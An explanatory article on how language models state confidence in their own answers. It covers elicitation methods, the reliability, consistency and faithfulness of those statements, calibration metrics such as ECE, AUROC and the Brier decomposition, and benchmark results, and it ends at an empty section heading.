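# Consistency, faithfulness and reliability of language models' verbalised confidence

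## What verbalised confidence is, and three ways to judge it

Verbalised confidence is the certainty that a language model states about its own answer, as a number or in words. For example, a chatbot asked to name the third president of the United States might answer "Thomas Jefferson" and add that it is 90% sure. The model generates the 90% the same way it generates the name, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number measures anything. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that gives a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and then, when the user asks about its confidence, replies that it is "100% confident".

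Whether to believe the 90% depends on its consistency, faithfulness and reliability. It is consistent if the model would still report 90% had the user worded the question differently, or had the answer read "Jefferson" without the first name. It is faithful if it matches how strongly the model itself favours Jefferson, as far as the model's probabilities, repeated answers or internal computations reveal it. The model's stated confidence is reliable if about nine in ten of all the answers it gives 90% are correct, and if its wrong answers tend to get lower numbers than its right ones.

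The three judgements also require different evidence. Jefferson was the third president, but one correct answer can't show whether 90% was the right confidence, so testing reliability requires many questions and an answer key. Testing faithfulness requires a second measurement of the same model. Testing consistency requires only more questioning. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that their consistency measures don't require knowing which answers are correct, which helps when correctness is hard to establish or disputed.

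### Ways of asking

In the simplest method, the model gives its answer and its confidence together. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) told models to read a question, answer it and give their confidence in the answer. A typical reply in the paper is "D, 90%", followed by a remark that the model may have misread the question or the options. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) call this a one-stage prompt. They also tried asking for several guesses, each with a probability, and keeping the guess with the highest probability. This version draws on the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

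A model can also rate its confidence after answering. Tian and colleagues used a two-stage prompt in which the model answers first, then assigns the answer a probability in a second round of the same conversation. Xiong and colleagues asked for the rating in a new chat session, reasoning that people find mistakes more easily in others' work than in their own. They also had the model rate each step of its reasoning, then multiplied the ratings. Ten steps rated 95% each give about 60%, so longer reasoning gets a lower overall rating even when the model is equally confident in each step.

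Some prompts ask the model to choose from a list of phrases instead of giving a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt that shows the model its earlier answer and defines ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Tian and colleagues left the phrases undefined and converted them to numbers afterwards in two ways. One used a social-media survey in which 123 people had put numbers on such expressions. The other used the model's own accuracy on a separate set of questions when it had chosen the same phrase. The second method also corrects some miscalibration, so it adjusts the model's reported confidence as well as interpreting it.

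Models also hedge without being asked for a rating, with phrases such as "I believe it was Jefferson" or "it was probably Jefferson". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) studies such phrases in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To compare hedges with numerical measures, researchers score their decisiveness, meaning how certain the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. Readers disagree about how certain a hedge sounds, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents each hedge as a distribution of perceived confidence. Two sentences can sound equally certain on average even when readers disagree much more about one of them.

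Sometimes no program can extract a confidence value from a free-text reply. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats this as a failure separate from miscalibration.

### Why ask the model at all

The main reason is that companies often expose little else about their models. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which companies still offer them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned values for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, only in some configurations. Google supplied them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with 3.0 Pro. Anthropic has never supplied them for Claude.

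The newer models that developers have tried also don't return log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether the absence was a bug and was told it was intended and applied to all 3.X models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), which compares a cheap fact-checking model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reports that a request for Astra's log-probabilities returned an error. Hidden states, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, stay on the company's servers, so *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests frontier models only on their stated confidence.

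Anyone can still put the same question to a closed model ten times and compare the answers, but that takes ten calls, while a stated number takes one or two. A stated number would also remain attractive if every company made token probabilities available, because it is about the claim, whereas token probabilities are about the wording. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the ones before it.

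### What the report can be compared with

Faithfulness compares a model's verbalised confidence with its internal confidence. Researchers estimate internal confidence in several ways, and the estimates can disagree.

**Token probability.** After the question about the third president, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and "Thomas" may receive most of it. Combining the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives a score for that exact wording. The method works best when each possible answer is a single token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's models on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and in the largest model the probabilities of the letters matched the rate of correct answers well. Free-form answers are harder to score because the probability is divided among "Washington",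 "George Washington, the first US president" and every other way of naming the same man, so the score for any one wording can be low even when the model has no real doubt about the answer.

**P(True).** Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question and its own proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A. It resembles a self-rating, although the model never states a percentage. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated. It improved with examples, and on short questions it also improved when the model saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them.

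**Repeated sampling.** Kadavath and colleagues illustrate those five attempts with the question about the third president. Jefferson appears twice, and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. If the chatbot that reported 90% had produced this list, its sampling agreement for Jefferson would be 40%. To count the answers, someone must decide which ones mean the same thing, and researchers usually leave that to another language model. A related measure, semantic entropy, describes how widely the answers spread across different meanings.

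The variation between a model's sampled answers comes from the random choice of tokens. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that reading this variation as uncertainty about the world assumes that the model produces each answer as often as it "believes" it. This assumption can fail when a question has many right answers. One example, which Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, is the request to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, but its answers would almost never agree.

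**Hidden states.** A researcher with access to a model's weights can record the numbers it computes at each layer and train a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to predict from them whether the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues trained an early related predictor, P(IK), for "I know", to estimate from the question alone how often the model would answer correctly, using 30 sampled answers per question as the target. It was well calibrated on trivia, which it was trained on, but often badly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion. This training also adjusted the entire model, so P(IK) does not measure only what the model represented beforehand. Any trained predictor has a milder form of this problem, because its output depends on its training labels as well as the model.

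### Where the method came from

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced the term "verbalized probability" in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example paired GPT-3's answer with a confidence equal to its accuracy on problems of that type. On new questions with several correct answers, the stated confidences had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms, lower being better), against 37.4 for the model's token probabilities. On multiplication and division, the stated confidences scored 15.5, worse than the token probabilities (10.4) and about the same as a constant guess (15.3). So GPT-3 could learn to state meaningful confidences, but they were not reliably better than its token probabilities.

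In the same paper, Lin and colleagues separate reliability from faithfulness, though neither concept had a settled name yet. They observe that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share.

Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues also tried asking a model to state, from 0% to 100%, how confident it was that it could answer a question. They saw no major gains in early experiments and turned to the trained predictor instead. Interest in verbalised confidence revived with the arrival of chatbots that companies had fine-tuned on human preferences, a process that can distort token probabilities. Tian and colleagues found that such models could give usable confidence figures without special training. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, the calibration error fell from 0.140 when probabilities were estimated from ten samples to 0.068 when the model stated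 its answer and confidence in a single response. For Claude 1 on science questions, however, the error rose from 0.216 to 0.265.

Xiong and colleagues found less encouraging results in the same year. Verbalised confidence from GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna on school mathematics problems mostly fell between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, while accuracy was much lower. The two results are compatible, because verbalised confidence can improve on a poor alternative and still be far too high.

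All of these measurements were made on old models and are a poor guide to those of 2026. Hsiao gives direct evidence that prompting advice goes out of date. A prompt that warned models of their past overconfidence and made them argue both sides lowered balanced accuracy in judging factual claims by 1.8 percentage points for the models Hsiao groups as pre-2025, but raised it by 0.7 points for post-2025 models. The one-stage question is still in use, however, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) asks it of GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

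### One vocabulary for several literatures

These papers use the same three names for different things. In weather forecasting and related fields, "reliability" means calibration alone, and the charts of confidence against accuracy that Xiong and colleagues call reliability diagrams follow that usage. In psychometrics, the science of mental testing, a reliable test gives the same person much the same score twice, which is closer to consistency. But "consistency" often refers to agreement among sampled answers. A model can be highly consistent in that sense, answering "Jefferson" every time, while its stated confidence varies from 60% to 95%.

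"Faithfulness" has the most varied meanings of the three terms. Matta and colleagues use it for invariance to rewording, arguing that an estimate that changes with the phrasing cannot be tracking one underlying belief. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the decisiveness of a model's wording with its internal confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* measures how surprised a reader would be on learning the truth, so it judges faithfulness by correctness. In other work, such as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the word refers to written reasoning rather than confidence.

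| Source and its term | What it measures | Name in what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Matta and colleagues: faithfulness | Same confidence after rewording of question or answer | Consistency |
| Matta and colleagues: structural coherence | Obedience to the rules of probability across related questions | Coherence, a form of consistency |
| Matta and colleagues: usefulness | Match with correctness | Reliability |
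| Xia and colleagues: robustness, stability | Same confidence under equivalent prompts or equivalent answers | Consistency |
| Xiong and colleagues: consistency | Share of sampled answers that agree | Sampling agreement |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*: faithfulness | Surprise when the truth comes out | Reliability |

Verbalised confidence is consistent if it stays the same under changes that should not matter. It should also be sensitive, meaning that it changes when the meaning of the rated answer changes, because a model that gave 90% to everything would pass every test of consistency. Reliability covers both calibration (for example, nine in ten of the answers given 90% are right) and discrimination (right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones). Faithfulness is agreement between the stated confidence and an internal measure, whether or not the answer is true. The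 chatbot's 90% could be close to its P(True) and far from its sampling agreement, so a faithfulness score means little unless we know which internal measure was used.

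## Reliability: does stated confidence match how often the model is right?

Reliability combines calibration (stated percentages match accuracy) and discrimination (right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones), and a model can have one without the other. Some researchers use "calibration" for either. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for example, uses it to mean discrimination.

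### One hundred questions, two models

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A gives 60% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 95% confidence for 50 answers, 48 of which are right, and 55% for the other 50, 12 of which are right.

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust, because all its answers fall on the same side of any confidence threshold. Model B is badly overconfident on half the questions, yet if someone accepted only the answers it gave with 95% confidence, just two in fifty would be wrong. This matters to companies that let a model act unsupervised when its confidence is above some threshold. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) points out that a threshold on a calibrated score sets a minimum for expected accuracy, but that calibration alone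 doesn't make the score useful for deciding when a model can act unsupervised.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σₖ wₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here wₖ is the share of all answers that fall in bin k, pₖ is their average stated confidence and qₖ is the share of them that are right. Model A's answers all fall in one bin, where average stated confidence equals the share that are right, so its ECE is 0. Model B's is 0.5 × |0.95 − 0.96| + 0.5 × |0.55 − 0.24| = 0.16.

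Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It considers every pair of one right and one wrong answer:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Model B has 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 × 38 = 1,824 of them, and 552 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,824 + 276) / 2,400 = 0.875. Every pair is a tie for Model A, so it scores 0.5, the same as random ratings. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so halving all of Model B's percentages would not change its score.

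The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Model A scores 0.24 and Model B about 0.159, so Model B comes out ahead despite its worse ECE.

### What the Brier score is made of

Take a group of answers that all carry the same confidence p, and suppose a share q of them are right. Each right answer adds (1 − p)² to the score and each wrong one adds p², so the group's average is

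q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for miscalibration. The rest, q(1 − q), remains even when the model states the group's accuracy exactly, and it is small only if nearly all the answers in the group are right or nearly all are wrong. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) goes on from this identity to the formula for all groups together, where a is the model's overall accuracy:

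Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

Murphy published this decomposition in 1973, and *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits it as the first of its kind. Its three parts are a calibration term, the resolution (how much the groups' accuracies vary around the overall accuracy) and the uncertainty, which depends only on how often the model is right.

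| | ECE | AUROC | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 0.875 | 0.048 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.159 |

Model B loses 0.048 through miscalibration but gains 0.130 by separating easy questions from hard ones. Miscalibration is also easier to correct than a failure to separate questions. Someone who knew Model B's record could read its "55%" as 24%, but Model A states 60% for every question, so no relabelling could show which of its answers are more likely to be right.

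Resolution measures discrimination but ignores its direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a classifier that always predicts the opposite of the truth has the highest possible resolution. Its AUROC would be 0, and its whole penalty would come from the calibration term. The formula is exact only when all answers in a bin share one stated confidence. Bins that mix different values leave a small remainder, and *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) reports that the exact form of the three terms is still disputed.

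### Why ECE can reward an uninformative report

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. The Brier score has this property. If a model's real chance of being right is q, its expected score for reporting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q.

ECE doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If Model B's reported confidence were corrected to 96% and 24% on its two groups, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.110. If it then reported 60% for everything, its ECE would still be 0, but its Brier score would rise to 0.24. A developer who selected models by ECE alone would have no reason to prefer the more informative version.

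Model A is a constant reporter, a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to show that calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, and *Calibration in Context* (2026) uses the same kind of forecast as the reference point for its uncertainty term. A constant reporter with accuracy a has a Brier score of a(1 − a), so comparing a model's Brier score with this value shows whether its stated confidence does better than one fixed number.

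A model can improve its Brier score by answering more questions correctly, without getting better at judging its answers, because the score's uncertainty term shrinks as accuracy moves away from 50%. Unlike decision-based scores, the Brier score also doesn't account for some mistakes being more harmful than others.

### Bins and question sets

Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, because overconfidence in one part of a wide bin cancels underconfidence in another. With a single bin, Model B, which averages 75% confidence and 60% accuracy, would have an ECE of 0.15 instead of 0.16. Very narrow bins hold few answers each, so chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, which raise the ECE.

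There is no standard way to divide confidences into bins. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) uses 15 bins of equal width. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten, plus an eleventh for answers rated at exactly 100%. The bin boundaries matter because models often give round numbers. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the confidences from ordinary chat models, and 61.1% of those from reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), were multiples of five. Many answers therefore fall exactly on a boundary such as 90%, and whether they are counted with the 80s or the 90s depends on the evaluator's convention.

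The choice of questions matters much more. Model B would have an ECE of 0.01 on a test containing only questions like its first fifty, and 0.31 on one containing only questions like the other fifty. Calibration is therefore a property of a model together with a set of questions.

Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with accuracy in 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, after preregistering their analysis plan. Across all their question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Their LifeEval test varies difficulty while keeping everything else fixed. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. Stated confidence was 34.2% for the one-year margin,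 where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Its simplest explanation is statistical. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones, so almost any model will show overconfidence on a test made of hard questions. The reasoning models' confidence followed difficulty more closely, with an average ECE on LifeEval of 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models.

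### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) is designed to test stated confidence rather than accuracy. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the team keeps private so that they don't leak into training data. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter are calculations in which one rounding mistake leads to a plausible wrong option. The rest ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

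Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time giving a letter and their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess among the four options. The team counted a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have made the models that refuse most on hard questions look better than they were. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question.

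The table shows the top of the ranking and the bottom five models. The constant reporter's score is a(1 − a), calculated from each model's accuracy, a.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant reporter with the same accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
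| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. The Brier scores are weak support for this, because Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 tie to three decimal places and both vary more than that from run to run. The decomposition makes a better case. Gemini reaches 0.103 largely by being right more often, and its stated confidence improves on the constant reporter by only 0.040. Claude's improves on it by 0.079 and the volunteer's by 0.103, more than any model's. A smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins also separates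 the two models more clearly than the binned one, at 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini.

The bottom five all score worse than 0.1875, which the team calls the calibrated-random baseline. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence would get this score. The baseline is slightly odd for models that are right more than half the time, because their uncertainty term is larger than the guesser's. Compared with a guesser of equal accuracy who always states the same confidence, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do a little better, Gemini 2.5 Pro ties and Claude Sonnet 4 does slightly worse. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does much worse. Nearly all its ratings were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they bore little relation to whether its answers were right.

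Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested, so a recent release date does not guarantee good calibration. Larger models did better, and more reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models were underconfident: they stated 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that. These results come from 200 questions in English, and the human comparison used only one person.

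### Newer models

The longest public record of calibration comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists each model's accuracy and a calibration error based on its stated confidence. The error is a root mean square, so large gaps between confidence and accuracy count for more than they do in ECE. When the test appeared, models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80 points. The leading entry now has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points.

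Rising accuracy would have produced much of that improvement even if models' confidence had become no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave 94% confidence on every question would also have a calibration error of 39 at that accuracy, and a constant 90% would have given an error of more than 80 at the initial accuracy. The test was also hard for models by design, because contributors could submit only questions that several frontier systems had failed. Given the hard-easy effect, overconfidence on such a test is expected.

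Still, difficulty can't explain the differences between models on the same questions. The second and third entries have almost identical accuracies, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies the third entry as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and lists calibration errors of 38 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 47 for Claude Opus 4.7. A model with Gemini's accuracy would have an error of 51 if it stated 97% confidence every time. The average confidence of the model with an error of 20 can't have been much above 66%.

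Calibration errors are much smaller on easier tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* reports median ECEs of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5 on 15 text-annotation tasks from social science. The other 16 language models all had errors above 0.157. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

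GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did far worse at predicting its success on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had it list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each before trying. After the team removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled 9. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every conjecture a probability of 50%.

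Its AUROC was nevertheless 0.714. The 17 problems it rated at 75% or more yielded four solutions, against five from the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would have benefited from trying the highest-rated problems first. Under Murphy's decomposition, the paper's figures for each confidence band imply a calibration term of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. Recalibration would remove most of the penalty, but the corrected forecasts would improve only slightly on a constant forecast of 10%. Nine successes are also too few to estimate an AUROC precisely.

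### Could wrong answer keys explain the overconfidence?

Grading errors can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, but the grader marks one in ten answers incorrectly. The measured accuracy will be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, nine points below the stated confidence. If the model instead states 50% and is right half the time, the errors cancel, so faulty grading most distorts the scores of models that are confident with good reason.

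If evaluators know the error rate, they can reverse the calculation: (0.86 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.95. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) extends this correction to several annotators whose error rates differ and must be estimated. According to the same paper, adjusting a model to match its annotators can worsen its calibration against the truth. Random label errors affect discrimination less than calibration. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026), flipping 30% of the labels lowered one model's discrimination score only from 20.90 to 18.42.

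FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be incorrect, according to another version of the exam's Wikipedia article. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then had experts review the whole exam. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

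With the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 40 to 32, so the faults that reviewers fixed had caused about a fifth of the apparent miscalibration. The change was much larger on the questions whose wording or answer they had altered, where GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. An error of 28 is still large, and it may be an underestimate, because frontier models helped to flag and check the disputed items, which could have biased the corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

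Overconfidence also appears in tests that don't depend on a doubtful answer key. LifeEval compares stated confidence with probabilities from life tables, so no one has to mark individual answers. In the study of open conjectures, the proof checker Lean verified the model's solutions, although a couple of the proofs take some geometric facts as given. Khaitan and colleagues also report results for all 100 problems before any clean-up. The ECE was 0.494 before clean-up and 0.513 after, and the AUROC was 0.709 before and 0.714 after.

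## Consistency: does the report stay the same when it should, and change when it should?

Errors in an answer key can't affect consistency tests, because the tests don't use one. Suppose a model answers the question about the third president with "Thomas Jefferson" and states 90% confidence. An evaluator can repeat the request, reword it, ask for a number from 0 to 20 instead of a percentage, or shorten the answer to "Jefferson". The model should still report 90%, or 18 on the shorter scale. If the evaluator asks how likely it is that the third president was someone else, the model should reply 10%. But if the answer changes to "James Monroe", the confidence should normally change too.

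### Repeating the request

The number a model states is usually one random draw from a distribution. Suppose that after "Thomas Jefferson" the model gives probability 0.6 to "95", 0.3 to "90" and 0.1 to "85". Two identical requests would produce reports that differ by 3.3 points on average. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, both replies would be "95". They would agree only because of the setting, and the agreement would hide the spread of probability across the three numbers.

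Random sampling does not spread confidence reports evenly over the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) ran most of their experiments at temperature 0 but repeated some at temperature 1, where 88.1% of GPT-5.2's reports were still multiples of five.

Repeating an identical request is mainly useful as a baseline for the other tests. If identical requests produce reports 3 points apart, a rewording that moves them by 4 has had little effect beyond random variation. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared different wordings in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* without measuring this baseline. They collected DeepSeek Flash's ratings at temperature zero, so chance should explain little of the variation in its reports. Claude Sonnet 5, the other model they tested, doesn't accept a temperature setting, so its results mix the effect of wording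 with an unknown amount of random variation.

### Rewording the prompt

Meyer and colleagues had each model answer 100 trivia questions, dropped one with a disputed answer, and asked for the model's confidence in the other 99 answers in three ways. They first asked for the probability that the answer was correct, then reworded the question and used a scale from 0 to 100. Finally, they asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 100%. The second and third wordings changed the reported confidence from the first by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average, depending on the model and the wording. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold, so a company that accepted only answers above 80% would treat those answers differently because of the wording.

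DeepSeek's calibration also depended on when it was asked for its confidence. Its ECE rose from 0.029 when it stated its confidence together with the answer to 0.133 when it gave the rating afterwards. The later ratings were too low, averaging 77.6% on answers that were right 90.9% of the time. Sonnet's ECE rose less, from 0.048 to 0.075. The effects on discrimination are harder to judge because each model gave only eight or nine wrong answers. One rewording raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while both lowered Sonnet's.

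Rewording the question itself can also change the model's answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, moving the instruction ahead of the text lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at classifying news stories from 74.7% to 27.6%. A model whose confidence stayed the same through such a drop would be consistent but much less well calibrated.

Xia and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing confidence only across prompts that lead to the same answer. They define robustness as

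Robustness = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ SD(cᵢ₁, cᵢ₂, …)

Here N is the number of questions, cᵢ₁, cᵢ₂ and so on are the confidences for question i under the different prompts, and SD is their standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the confidence on each question was the same under every prompt. If the reports on a question all lie within a range ε, their standard deviation can't exceed ε/2, so a model whose reports on the same question never differ by more than 10 points scores at least 0.95. A model can also score this high when its confidence varies widely on a few questions, because the score is an average over all questions.

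Xia and colleagues applied this measure to ten methods of estimating confidence, using 11 models that included GPT-4o and open models of 7 to 123 billion parameters. They took 1,000 test questions from each of four collections (Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA) and wrote ten versions of the instruction to answer. GPT-4o decided which answers had the same meaning, and two people checked a sample of its groupings and approved 96.5% and 97.5% of them. The calculation included only the prompts that led to the same answer as the default one, which were between 64% and 88% of the prompts, depending on the collection.

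Verbalised confidence had an average robustness of 0.986, equivalent to a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but this test varied only the instruction to answer, not the request for confidence. A second test varied the confidence request in seven ways, using different scales, replacing "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or offering a list of phrases. Robustness fell to 0.913, equivalent to a standard deviation of 8.7 points, which means that the highest and lowest reports were at least 17 points apart on average. Some of that gap comes from converting phrases to numbers. The team's table gives the strongest phrase, "Almost Certain", a value of 95%, so if a model stated 100% in one format and chose that phrase in another, its confidence would appear to differ by five points.

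Stated confidence can be far less consistent on a single question than on average. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers to ten wordings of a question about the element with the symbol Ti, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times. In contrast, when asked for the electrode at which oxidation occurs, Qwen-14B answered "the anode" with 95% confidence under all ten wordings.

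Matta and colleagues reworded the questions themselves and compared the model's highest confidence under each wording, whichever answer received it. In their main experiment, the confidence stated by Qwen-30B, a reasoning model, differed by only 0.025 between two wordings. In nine other models, the average spread across several wordings ranged from 0.12 to 0.64. These results aren't directly comparable, because more wordings give more chances for an extreme report and the smaller experiment covered only 35 facts. Still, they show that the near-perfect robustness in Xia and colleagues' first test depends on keeping both the answer and the confidence request fixed.

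Larger models aren't reliably more consistent. In Matta and colleagues' experiment, the spread in sampling agreement rose from 0.252 in the smallest Llama model to 0.625 in the largest, but it was wider in the smaller of the two Gemma models (0.677 against 0.541). Xia and colleagues found that verbalised confidence generally became more robust as models grew.

### When the reply contains no usable number

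Changing a prompt can leave almost no confidence values to compare. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports the share of replies from which a program could extract a confidence value. For Mistral-7B on SST-2, a sentence-classification test, that share was 0.2% with one wording of the task and 98.8% with another, although the confidence request was identical. With the first wording, asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the share to 32.4%. On ARC-Challenge, a reasoning test, the same change raised it from 20.6% to 77.6%.

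Discarding unreadable replies may leave an unrepresentative set of answers, so the study calculates verbal calibration only where at least 80% of the replies are readable. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, all five of its main models were overconfident in both formats, and for four of them the overconfidence changed by less than ten points between formats. The gap between Llama-3.2-3B's confidence and its accuracy fell from 60 points to 32, but only one of its three prompts in the percentage format produced enough readable replies. The study's models all have at most 8 billion parameters, and frontier models probably follow format instructions more reliably.

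### Changing the response scale

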